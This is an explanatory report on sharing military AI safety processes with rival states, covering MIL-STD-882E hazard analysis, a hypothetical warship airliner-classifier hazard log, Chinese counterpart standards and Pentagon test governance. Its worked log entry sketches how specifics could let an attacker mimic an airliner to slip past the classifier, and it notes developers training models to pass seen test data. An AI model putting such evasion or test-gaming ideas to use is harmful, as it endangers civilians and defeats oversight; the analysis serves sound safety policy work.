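# Sharing Safety Processes for Military AI with Rival States

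## What it means to share safety processes but not techniques

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of a military task that would otherwise need human perception or judgement. It may pick out vehicles in a drone's video feed, steer an aircraft without a pilot or suggest targets to a commander. Much of it is narrow, built for one weapon or sensor, but armed forces are also beginning to use general-purpose models, the kind behind commercial chatbots. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites partnerships between defence contractors and prominent AI companies, and treats it as likely that armed forces will use such models to augment their existing tools.

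In this setting, an accident is an unintended death, injury, damage or engagement (an attack on a target). American military texts use the word "mishap", which the Pentagon defines, in wording the Department of the Air Force reproduces, as an unplanned event or series of events that results in injury, occupational illness or damage to property. Armed forces had such accidents long before AI. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) recall the many cases in which militaries mistook civilian aircraft for targets and killed most or all of the people on board. They reserve the word "accident" for malfunctions of an AI system and treat its inappropriate use by leaders or operators as a separate danger. The definition used here is wider and includes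 cases where an operator misreads a display and a missile hits an airliner.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, though it may exist for a long time without causing one. For example, if a targeting program was trained only on summer images, the hazard is present all summer but might cause an accident when the first snow falls.

System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies hazards and reduces their risk over a system's whole life, from design through testing and use to disposal. Its main American text is the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). Engineers who follow it eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk where they cannot. They document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, choose measures to reduce it, carry those measures out, verify that they worked, obtain formal acceptance of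 the remaining risk, and manage that risk while the system is in service. The standard defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. An official therefore has to decide whether a weapon is safe enough, because engineers cannot settle that by measurement alone.

Test and evaluation (T&E) means testing a system and judging the results against its requirements. It is especially important for AI because nobody writes out the rules a trained model uses to tell a lorry from a tank, so nobody can check those rules by reading them.

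One proposed way to help a rival avoid military AI accidents without improving its weapons is to share how safety work is organised but withhold the engineering. A state has reasons to care about its rival's accidents. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, lists crises caused by failures of autonomous military systems among the risks that may call for international cooperation. It also notes that the United States gave the Soviet Union technology for permissive action links, which are locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because making the Soviet Union safer also made the United States safer. Diplomats call this kind of exchange a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers risk through transparency and cooperation. Unlike arms control, it does not limit either side's forces.

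### Process, technique and operational data

The proposal depends on separating three kinds of knowledge. A process specifies who must check what, when, with what authority, and what records they must keep. A technique is an engineering method for finding, measuring or fixing failures. Operational data are facts about a particular system, such as test results, thresholds and target signatures.

Suppose a drone finds armoured vehicles with an image classifier, a program that sorts what a camera sees into categories. Its makers want to be sure that it does not mistake a bus for a troop carrier. One safety process would require a test team from outside the programme to test each new version of the classifier in poor visibility and file the results, and a named officer to sign for the remaining risk, before that version flies with live weapons. The techniques are the methods for testing and improving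 the classifier. The test team might gradually add haze to recorded images until the classifier makes mistakes, and the engineers might then retrain it on those mistakes. The operational data include the error rate at a given range in haze, the confidence score above which the drone may attack, and the heat pattern it uses to recognise one type of vehicle.

A rival that receives only the safety process learns that someone should test a drone's classifier in haze and have the power to stop its release. It does not learn how to build a classifier that works well in haze or, more usefully in a war, that a particular drone works badly in it.

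Processes become harder to separate from techniques as they are described in more detail. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, examined what American and Chinese participants could safely discuss in Track 2 dialogues, the unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different states. They worried that such talks could spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems (proliferation) or unintentionally disclose how capable a country's own systems already are. They rated most talk about good safety practice as low-risk on both counts, but with exceptions. A developer that explains in detail how it audits its models for misuse might expose facts about their architecture or training data. If it merely mentions that it has started testing for some dangerous capability, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models are close to having it.

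A rule that requires haze tests for a drone's infrared camera at a stated range reveals the sensor and roughly the distance at which the drone is meant to fight, even though it is only a rule about testing. A rule that appears suddenly suggests a recent failure. How much technical information a process contains depends on how detailed it is, so the label "process" is a poor guide to what sharing it would reveal.

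### Safety methods that also improve performance

Governments have reason to withhold safety techniques because the techniques can do more than make systems safer. RAND's standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that earn better ratings. The method can make a model adhere to freedom and equality, as Americans might wish, or equally well to Chinese Communist Party ideology. Guest and Williams argue that RLHF improves a developer's ability to steer a model, which lowers the risk of misbehaviour but also makes the model more valuable to its owner, including for offensive purposes.

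RAND describes two less direct ways that safety work can improve capabilities. An evaluation that measures how well a model can assist a cyberattack could also be used to train it to do so. Research into the inner workings of models, which scientists pursue largely to check that systems are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, but they suit developers who are short of computing power, such as Chinese firms under American export controls on chips.

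Shoker and colleagues argued in 2023 that performance and safety are separate lines of research, so states could coordinate on safety while restricting access to work on performance. They contrasted a model that can produce information about nuclear physics (a capability) with one that refuses to give details of bomb-making (a safety measure). The distinction holds for the refusal itself, but less well for the method that produces it, since a developer can use the same training to make a model comply. The separation looks weaker still for weapons. If engineers improve a drone's classifier so that it mistakes fewer buses for troop carriers, the drone also wastes fewer munitions.

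RAND partly accepts the objection that withholding techniques is futile because China's skilled researchers will eventually find most of the same methods. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

A January 2025 RAND commentary suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and engage on risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. Other possible topics include frameworks like the one from the American standards institute NIST, "red lines" that mark when a system's behaviour deserves greater concern, and lessons from setting up a government safety institute. Discussing these topics would generally at least avoid leaking the most sensitive technical insights. RAND also expects that American officials, who were still debating incident reporting, could learn from China's experience with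 it. All three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it.

The commentary bases its argument on examples and does not estimate how much capability a given exchange would transfer. A more systematic comparison appeared three months later.

### Four areas of cooperation against four risks

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judged four areas of existing or proposed international cooperation against four risks. Cooperation could advance the global frontier of dangerous capabilities or help a rival catch up with the leader. It could also expose sensitive information outside AI itself, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure, or give a malicious partner an opening to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in jointly built software.

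Verification procedures are technical methods for confirming claims about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are codified procedures and best practices, including safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is shared computing resources and software tools for safety research. Evaluations are methods for measuring what a system can do and how safely it behaves.

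The ratings of Bucknall and colleagues came out as follows:

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
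| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols alone have the lowest risk rating in every column, mainly because writing one codifies existing knowledge. If all parties already have that knowledge, the work neither gives a rival new expertise nor advances the frontier. Drafting a protocol also gives no one access to another party's AI systems, so there is little to sabotage. The remaining danger is political, since states and companies have sometimes used international standard-setting to further their own interests.

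Infrastructure is harder to share safely because it has many uses. A partner could use computing resources meant for safety research for other purposes, and a country that builds on its existing systems may have to reveal details of them. Much of the risk in sharing evaluations comes from elicitation, the craft of getting the best possible performance from a model. Telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A rival that learns how to test a model to its limit may also learn how to improve it. A precise measure of a dangerous capability also gives a target to anyone who wants to develop it, and tests in fields such as chemical or biological weapons draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard. Bucknall and colleagues therefore call verification and protocols less challenging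 than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not recommend avoiding the latter two.

They study AI safety research in general and do not examine weapons, which affects how far the ratings carry over. They note that exposure depends on a protocol's focus and specificity, and they give detailed best practices on national security as an example of a sensitive area. They suggest that partners avoid such areas and cooperate on the rest. Two militaries discussing the safety of their weapons cannot avoid national security altogether, so "minimal" is better read as what a carefully general protocol might achieve than as a forecast for military protocols.

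The ratings also measure only the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues say that they did not set out to study the specific benefits of each area. If a protocol is harmless to share because both sides already know its contents, it is unclear what the rival gains by receiving it. One possible answer is that a military may know it ought to test in haze but have no one with the authority to delay a release until the tests are done. A process can supply that authority, or at least a model of it, without new engineering.

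### Leakage and prevention

Sharing safety processes could also make a rival more willing to field military AI. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster, and warns that help on some nontechnical topics could have the same effect. It cites the history of nuclear locks, which American officials declined to share with Pakistan, partly because they feared that firmer control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and increase the overall risk. A rival's commanders who trust their safety reviews may likewise field an AI system they would otherwise have kept in trials. The rival might then be a more formidable opponent, or it might put a slightly safer but still unreliable system where a failure could set off a crisis.

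RAND does not say which nontechnical topics it has in mind. Sharing processes that end in permission to field a weapon seems the most likely to speed up a rival's fielding, and how much depends on what is holding the rival back. If its commanders are waiting because they doubt the system, a credible review procedure removes that obstacle. If they plan to field the system whatever the reviewers say, better reviews will speed them up little and may still catch some faults.

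A state deciding whether to share a safety process must therefore answer two questions. The first is whether sharing it would leak capability, which could happen if the process contains techniques, reveals data about the state's own weapons, or gives the receiver the confidence to field its systems sooner. The second is whether the process would still prevent accidents without the techniques behind it. A rule that requires tests in haze does little for a team that cannot reproduce haze and has no experience of how classifiers fail in it. Part of that experience is tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by working together.

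The tests conflict. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that protocols suit cooperation between governments especially well when they specify outcomes to reach rather than actions to take. For the drone, that would mean writing "the system shall not attack civilian vehicles" and leaving out the test team, the haze and the officer's signature. A rival could learn almost nothing about the sender's weapons from that sentence, but its engineers would also learn almost nothing about how to avoid hitting the bus.

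## Hazard analysis and the hazard log

Engineers given an instruction such as "the system shall not attack civilian vehicles" still have to discover how the system might come to do so. In American weapons programmes, this work follows the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E. Engineers record it in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its risk, the measures against it and who accepted the remaining risk. The log is a useful test of the proposal to share processes because its column headings describe almost nothing but process, while its entries can include details as specific as the range at which a sensor fails.

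A hypothetical warship has an air-defence system with a classifier that labels radar tracks as civil, friendly or hostile aircraft. The hazard is that the classifier may label an airliner as hostile. The accident is that the ship then shoots the airliner down.

### From the plan to the signature

If a contract cites the standard without naming any of its tasks, the contractor must follow only the definitions and general requirements. The standard also has 25 tasks that cover management, analysis, evaluation and verification in more detail, and each applies only if the contract names it.

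Work starts with a written plan in which the programme manager (the government official in charge of the system) and the contractor set out how safety fits into the rest of the engineering, which requirements apply, how officials will accept risks and how everyone will track hazards. Their log must record at least each hazard, the accident it could cause, the risk assessments, the measures considered and chosen, the hazard's current status, the verification that risk fell, and every formal acceptance of risk. An optional task adds fields such as the hazard's cause and the operating mode in which it arises.

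The team then looks for hazards in the hardware, the software, the links between them, the people who use them and the place where they are used. It also draws on accident records and lessons from similar older systems. For the warship, an analyst might ask what happens when an airliner's transponder (the device that answers a radar with the aircraft's identity) stops replying, or when the ship sails close to a coastal airport. The standard requires a systematic search, but people who know radar and trained models have to supply the questions.

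For each hazard, the team judges how bad the accident could be. A hazard belongs in a category if it could lead to any one of the outcomes in that category's row.

| Severity | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible damage | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible damage | $1 million to under $10 million |
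| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible damage | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

It then judges how likely the accident is over the life of one item, here one ship, and looks up the risk level in a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
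|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that one may assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
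| Eliminated: cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Under the standard, numbers are generally preferable to these phrases where a programme has representative data on how often something happens, and "improbable" usually means less than one in a million. The standard defines the phrases separately for a whole fleet, because a navy with many ships of one type can reasonably expect to see an accident that is remote for any one of them. The matrix never rates a hazard that could kill below Medium unless the team removes the hazard altogether. Training, warnings and doctrine do not count as removing it.

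Engineers choose measures in a fixed order of preference. The best option is to remove the hazard from the design, for instance by building the warship without an automatic firing mode. If they cannot do that, they alter the design to make the accident less likely or less severe, perhaps by adding a second sensor. The third option is an engineered safeguard, such as an interlock that blocks a launch against any track inside a published air route. Warning devices are fourth, and signs, procedures and training are last. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, teams should avoid relying on the last group alone. They must then check that the chosen measure is in place and works.

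Somebody must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. According to a National Defense Industrial Association briefing on Pentagon policy, the programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks must be accepted at the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks by the acquisition executive of the military service or agency concerned. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. Each acceptance covers one configuration of the system, with stated operating limits and in a stated environment. After the system enters service, its programme office maintains the log, and any new hazard or known risk that is revised upward needs a new acceptance.

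Who signs for a risk varies more than the matrix suggests. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, Air Force rules relabel the standard's Serious risks as Medium and let a group or division commander approve them without consulting anyone outside the centre. The centre's commander approves High risks and informs higher safety offices within five working days afterwards. A rival that copied the American matrix word for word would still have to decide how senior the signer must be and how free that person is to refuse.

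### How the standard grades software

The matrix requires a probability, but the standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out historical data as a basis for it. Engineers can estimate how fast a bearing will wear out by measuring other bearings, but most software is specific to its application. Programmes therefore grade software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how bad the resulting accident could be.

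The warship's classifier could fall into any of the five control categories, depending on how the crew uses it. The last column gives the criticality index, from 1 (most demanding) to 5, for an accident that could kill someone.

| Control category | What the software does | The classifier in this role | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | The ship fires on the label, too fast for anyone to stop it | 1 |
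| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in | The ship fires unless an officer vetoes the launch | 1 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | An officer orders the launch after separate sensors have confirmed the label | 2 |
| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | The label helps the crew to plan routine patrols | 3 |
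| No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | The classifier sorts old recordings for an archive | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work, which the standard calls the level of rigour. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing.

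A programme that skips this work must record the omission as a risk, rated High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal assessment so that somebody can accept the risk. A navy can therefore still send an unexamined classifier to sea if a senior official signs the decision, so the procedure protects airliners only to the extent that officials refuse.

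### Where an AI classifier strains the scheme

The rigour tasks depend on engineers finding faults by reading the software, which does not work for the learned rules of a trained model. Assurance for such a model has to come mostly from testing, so moving from index 2 to index 1, which adds code analysis, increases assurance less for a classifier than for ordinary software.

Tests of a classifier do at least produce an error rate, which seems to bring probability back in. Suppose that the warship's programme replays recordings of 4,000 departing airliners with their transponder replies deleted, and the classifier labels two of them as hostile. Suppose also that a ship meets ten such aircraft in its life while in automatic mode, and that officers fail to veto one wrong launch in ten. The chance of a shootdown is then

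2/4,000 × 10 × 1/10 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000 over the life of the ship. The standard lets programmes use numerical definitions of probability if they document them. If this one counts anything between one in a million and one in a thousand as Remote, the risk is Serious.

Each of those numbers is uncertain. Two errors are so few that the true rate could easily be three times as high, which would push the chance above one in a thousand and the risk up to High. The rate also holds only for aircraft like the ones in the recordings. The officer is the biggest difficulty, because behavior under attack is much harder to measure than a classifier's errors in a laboratory. In a crisis, with the crew expecting missiles, an officer might let every launch go ahead, which would raise the chance of a shootdown to one in 200 even if the software stayed the same.

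The control categories have a similar weakness. They give credit for independent safeguards, but an officer who sees only the classifier's label and the radar track behind it is not a very independent safeguard. A ship rated "redundant fault-tolerant" may therefore be close to autonomous in practice.

Retraining also complicates risk acceptance, because each acceptance covers one configuration in one environment. A new version of the model arguably needs a new signature, and so does the old version in a different sea. A programme that retrains its model every month would then need new acceptances at least monthly. Its officials might stop reading them, or define "configuration" so loosely that retraining no longer counts as a change.

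The severity scale poorly reflects why a rival would care about an accident. An accident that kills even one person is Catastrophic, so a fatal lorry crash and the loss of an airliner with 200 people aboard fall into the same category. The scale also does not account for the war that might follow. Programmes may adopt tailored definitions if their service formally approves them, and two rivals could in principle agree on an extra category for accidents likely to set off a crisis without disclosing anything about their weapons.

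### Revisions and AI guidance

The standard dates from 1969, according to the document history in GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1993). The 2012 edition, 882E, was first amended on 27 September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, by the consultant Hales (2023), explains that the amendment carried out part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. The amendment defines civilian harm and includes requirements on it among those a programme may have to meet. An airliner shot down during hostilities would fit the definition. Hales lists no change to the risk matrix or the software tables.

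The Pentagon has also considered dropping its own standard, because American law favors non-government standards where they are practical. Hales reports that a working group identified 31 candidates and found only one, an industry standard from SAE International, worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it because, among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix, too little on hazard tracking, and no requirement to get approval before exposing people to a hazard. In effect, the group considered these three parts of the process indispensable, and all of them concern who records and approves what.

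DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon officials, reported in the briefing *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office is represented in the group. If the Defense Standardization Council approves a revision, the Air Force will draft a new edition, 882F, in increments. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed the amended 882E as the latest version.

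Official AI guidance is limited. The Department of Defense calls it imperative to develop system safety engineering further to deal with autonomous systems and AI, and it refers engineers to a guide of safety precepts for unmanned systems. *System Safety Reference Documents*, a professional society's reading list, includes a joint-service guide to software safety from March 2018. None of this provides an agreed way to grade a trained model, so American officials who wanted to share a hazard process for military AI would first have to finish developing one.

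### A public procedure

Much of this material is already public. The 1993 edition of the Department of Defense's system safety standard, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), carries Distribution Statement A, which marks it as approved for unlimited public release, and Sweden's defence procurement agency hosts a copy. Hales lists the same statement among the 2023 additions to the standard, and a university in Rome offers the 2012 edition among its course materials. However export-control rules treat published material, a rival's engineers can read the severity scale, the risk matrix and the software categories.

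Foreign readers of MIL-STD-882E would find less help with the engineering. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a vehicle industry paper, criticises the standard for giving little definition of specific measures for each level of risk and proposes borrowing from a safety standard for cars. For methods of software analysis, 882E refers readers to a separate American handbook and a NATO publication. The *Air Force System Safety Handbook*, from the Air Force's safety centre (AFSC), covers much more. According to its introduction, however, practitioners will still need detailed guidance from their programme office and from experts at higher headquarters, to whom foreign readers have no access.

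### Chinese counterparts

Chinese engineers have had a similar procedure since at least the 1990s. Code of China's *Requirements for Safety of Space Product* (1999), a commercial translator's catalogue entry, gives the scope, definitions and contents of QJ 2236A, a Chinese aerospace-industry standard for spacecraft and launch rockets. The standard replaced a 1992 version, and the catalogue lists it as still valid. Several of its work items closely match tasks in the American standard.

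| QJ 2236A (1999) | MIL-STD-882E (2012) |
|---|---|
| System safety work plan | System safety program plan |
| Hazard tracking and risk management | Hazard tracking system |
| Preliminary hazard list and preliminary hazard analysis | Preliminary hazard list; preliminary hazard analysis |
| Subsystem hazard analysis and system hazard analysis | Subsystem hazard analysis; system hazard analysis |
| Operating and support hazard analysis | Operating and support hazard analysis |
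| Safety review of engineering changes and deviations | Review of engineering changes, deficiency reports, mishaps and waivers |
| Safety verification | Safety verification |
| Safety assessment | Safety assessment report |

Both documents also define a mishap in almost the same terms, including harm to the environment, and both let programmes tailor the tasks to the product. If the Chinese document borrows from the American one, it must draw on an edition earlier than 882E, which states that it reinstates older task descriptions.

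It is not documented whether QJ 2236A draws on an American model. Its references are all Chinese, and they include GJB/Z 99, a military engineering handbook for system safety. No public acknowledgement of an American model has come to light for that handbook or for GJB 900, China's general military standard on system safety. The similar task names make a common source likely, but some of them are ordinary terms in the field.

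Chinese military standards on related subjects borrow explicitly from American ones. *GJB 150A与GJB 150内容对比和分析(一)*, a Chinese journal article, describes GJB 150A, the military standard for environmental testing that took effect in August 2009, as a fully equivalent adoption of the relevant parts of the American MIL-STD-810F. The previous version drew on an earlier edition of MIL-STD-810. Code of China's *GJB899A 2009* (2009) reports that some contents of China's standard for reliability testing were modified to follow an American military handbook. Chinese standards writers plainly adopt American military standards when they find them useful. That weakens the case for offering China the procedure of 882E alone, though a contents page cannot show how faithfully engineers follow any of these standards, or whether the navy applies them to AI.

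### One hazard at four levels of detail

If the procedure is not secret, an exchange could add new information only through what people write in the log. The table shows an invented entry for the warship's classifier. The left-hand column alone is the blank form.

| Blank form | Generic hazard list | Entry with specifics removed | Full entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Classifier labels a civil aircraft as hostile | Classifier labels climbing airliners as hostile when transponder replies stop | Version 4.2 does so at 30–45 km, after three missed replies |
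| Cause | Training data differ from the place of use | Too few departures from coastal airports in the training data | 140 departures among 210,000 training tracks |
| Mode | Any mode that can lead to a launch | Automatic, with an officer's veto | Automatic; the officer has 8 seconds to veto |
| Accident | Ship shoots down a civil aircraft | Same | Same |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic; user to judge probability | Catastrophic, Occasional: High | Same; one chance in 110 per ship |
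| Measures | Broaden the training data; add an independent check | Retrain on recorded departures; require a second sensor to agree; raise the score needed for a hostile label | 6,000 departures added; infrared camera must agree; score raised from 0.90 to 0.97 |
| Verification | Test on civil traffic | Replay departures with transponder replies deleted; check that the system still detects missiles | 36 wrong labels in 4,000 before, 2 after; sea-skimming missiles detected in time fell from 99% to 96% |
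| Remaining risk and acceptance | User to complete | Catastrophic, Remote: Serious; executive officer accepts it for one software version | Same, for version 4.3 in the Baltic only |

A rival learns nothing about the ship from the blank form. An organisation with no hazard log could use the form to start one, and might find that nobody in its chain of command has the authority to fill in the last row. The form offers almost nothing to an organisation that already tracks hazards. A completed form does not guarantee safety. Britain, for example, lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft to a fire that the aircraft's safety case had failed to prevent.

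The generic list reveals only that the sender worries about shooting down airliners, as any navy would. It is useful as a prompt, because missile engineers who are used to looking for faulty fuses may not think to ask whether a model's training data match the waters where the ship will sail. The list would not help them find out whether their own classifier has this problem.

Once the specifics are removed, a rival can act on the entry. Its engineers could take recordings of airliners leaving their own coastal airports, delete the transponder replies and run the recordings through their classifier, without needing any of the sender's data. They would also know that the fix can make the system worse at detecting missiles, so they should test for both problems.

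This version, however, includes more than process. Replaying recordings with a signal missing is a technique for finding failures, and it provides most of the entry's value. It also improves the rival's combat performance somewhat, as any improvement to a classifier does. The entry reveals a little about the sender too. A reader could guess that the sender's own ships once had this fault, and an attacker might try flying a missile or drone along the path of a climbing airliner. The sender could reduce the risk by waiting until every ship has the fix, drawing on retired systems, or mixing in imagined hazards. It could also leave out the line about raising the score, which hints that the sender gave up some missile detection.

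The full entry gives an attacker something close to a set of instructions: the range at which to imitate an airliner, the officer's eight seconds to react, the classifier score the disguise must stay below, and the share of sea-skimming missiles that now get through. It adds much less to a rival's safety. A score of 0.97 from one classifier has no meaning for another, and the number of departures in one navy's training data is at best a rough guide to how many another will need. The only useful addition is the fall in wrong labels from 36 to 2, which is evidence that the measures worked. The sender could convey that without the figures by adding to the stripped entry that the fix removed more than nine-tenths of the errors.

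For this hazard, sharing the stripped entry provides most of the safety value without most of the military danger of sharing the full one. Other hazards would be harder to separate this way. If the fault lies in a sensor's basic limits, such as a radar that cannot separate two aircraft flying close together, the limit is the hazard, and removing it leaves only the generic list. Someone who understands both the engineering and the threat would have to judge what to share in each entry. They would also have to review the entries together, because twenty individually harmless ones about missing transponder replies would together reveal which signal the classifier depends on.

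## Test governance, independent review and safety documents

Engineers recorded 4,000 replayed departures and two wrong labels in the verification row of the log entry for the warship's classifier. Someone had to decide that 4,000 recordings were enough, that two errors were few enough and that the new version could go to sea. Test governance is the set of rules for who makes these decisions, when, and what evidence they need. Most of it is process, and the United States has already published a good deal of its own.

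The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which the Pentagon approved for unlimited public release, advises government test teams on systems that contain machine learning, since testers can treat older, hand-written AI as ordinary software. It covers developmental testing, in which engineers look for a system's limits while still building it. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary service members use the system in realistic conditions.

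### Who plans the tests and who can stop a release

In an American weapons programme, the manager responsible for building the system also organises its test planning. The manager charters a planning group and, with the chief engineer and representatives of the developmental and operational testers, draws up a table that pairs each future decision with the test data needed to make it. One row for the warship might pair the decision to permit automatic firing with results from replayed civil air traffic. A longer document, the test and evaluation master plan, covers the schedule, equipment and cost of the tests. It also sets the entry criteria, the conditions a system must meet before operational testing begins.

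Officials apply those criteria at a readiness review, where they examine the developmental results, the remaining technical risks and the certifications the system has received. They apply exit criteria at the end of a phase. Engineering development, for example, should not end until test results show a stable design that meets its requirements. Criteria are harder to relax if they are written before the results arrive. If the warship's plan allows two wrong labels in 4,000 and the classifier makes nine, the manager must request an exception.

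Several officials can hold up a system's testing or entry into service. Service members may not take part in operational testing until a safety evaluator has issued a Safety Release, and the evaluator must confirm again that the system is safe before it enters service. The Department of Defense expects safety authorities to ask for evidence that crews can spot harmful behaviour and stop it promptly.

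Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action also face two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the plans for building and testing the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, with the vice chairman, check that the testing was adequate and that engineers can reprogramme the weapon quickly if it goes wrong.

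These checks are less independent than they look. The test manager is typically also the safety evaluator, so the same person tests the system and certifies it. Early in a programme, the data scientists who prepare the training data may be the only people who check it. The department does expect government testers to insist on authority over any data reserved for independent tests. This safeguard is important because a developer who has seen the test data can train a model to pass.

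Reviewers also need access to the training data and the trained model. The default wording in American contracts may leave the first out of its definition of "data" and the second out of its definition of "software", so a test team may have no right to see either. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that testers may not even know which parts of a system use AI, and recommends contracts that require developers to tell them. A rival could copy such a clause without learning anything about an American weapon, and the clause would help any test team with secretive suppliers.

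The guidebook gives reviewers useful questions to ask. In its example, the makers of a chemical-attack detector earn their bonus for catching every attack, so training punishes missed attacks so heavily that the detector raises constant false alarms and soldiers cannot use it. A reviewer of the warship could ask whether its developers rewarded the classifier mainly for catching missiles, which would push it towards calling airliners hostile. Testers should also measure how well operator training works on representative service members, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews. If the warship's programme timed only its best officers, its estimate that officers miss one wrong launch in ten is too optimistic.

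### When an update needs a new test

Machine-learning systems change too often for engineers to assume, as they can with a missile's fuse, that the version in service is the one they tested. The Department of Defense concludes that fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past". Each retraining can fix one fault while introducing another, so tests of a new version have to cover its worst behaviour again as well as its average performance.

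Performance can also fall when nobody has changed the software, which testers call drift. The ship may move to a sea with different air traffic, an adversary may change its tactics, or dirt may collect on a camera lens. The department advises testers and users to agree on performance levels that will trigger an intervention, and to compare recent inputs with the model's training data. Those comparisons may require the ship to record inputs and outputs that no mission needs, so somebody must ask for the recording equipment while designers can still add it.

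American rules are much vaguer about how large a change requires retesting. The under secretary for research and engineering must monitor autonomous weapons for changes that require more tests, and officials who accredit a model must judge which revisions need a new check. When the guidebook came out, the armed services had not published procedures for checking machine-learning models. A rule that other militaries could copy might require the civil-traffic tests for every retrained version and the full set of tests for every new sea where the system will operate. Foreign militaries would have to write that rule themselves, as would much of the American military.

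### The Pentagon's independent test office

Developmental testers answer to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also helps develop new weapons. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing of major programmes and reports to Congress every year. Congress gave it responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. Much of its influence comes from its annual reports, because members of Congress use them to decide which weapons to fund.

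In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memo, he described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by law, and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days, but wrote that the office would continue to meet its legal duties.

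Congress asked its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the result, and GAO published *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) on 30 June. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the review's main figures. Hegseth's order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, a larger drop than in the earlier count because some of the 126 posts were empty. Staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in one fiscal year, after four years between 237 and 266. Some of the programmes that left oversight had finished testing, merged or ended, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny.

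Other findings bear more directly on AI. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though the office set up new units for cyber and space. Staff told the auditors they now covered more programmes, often outside their own field. The office also lost its deputy directors, who had ranked equal to two-star generals when dealing with the armed services. More junior staff replaced them while keeping their existing jobs. GAO (2026) adds that the end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. It warns that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but identifies no case where this happened.

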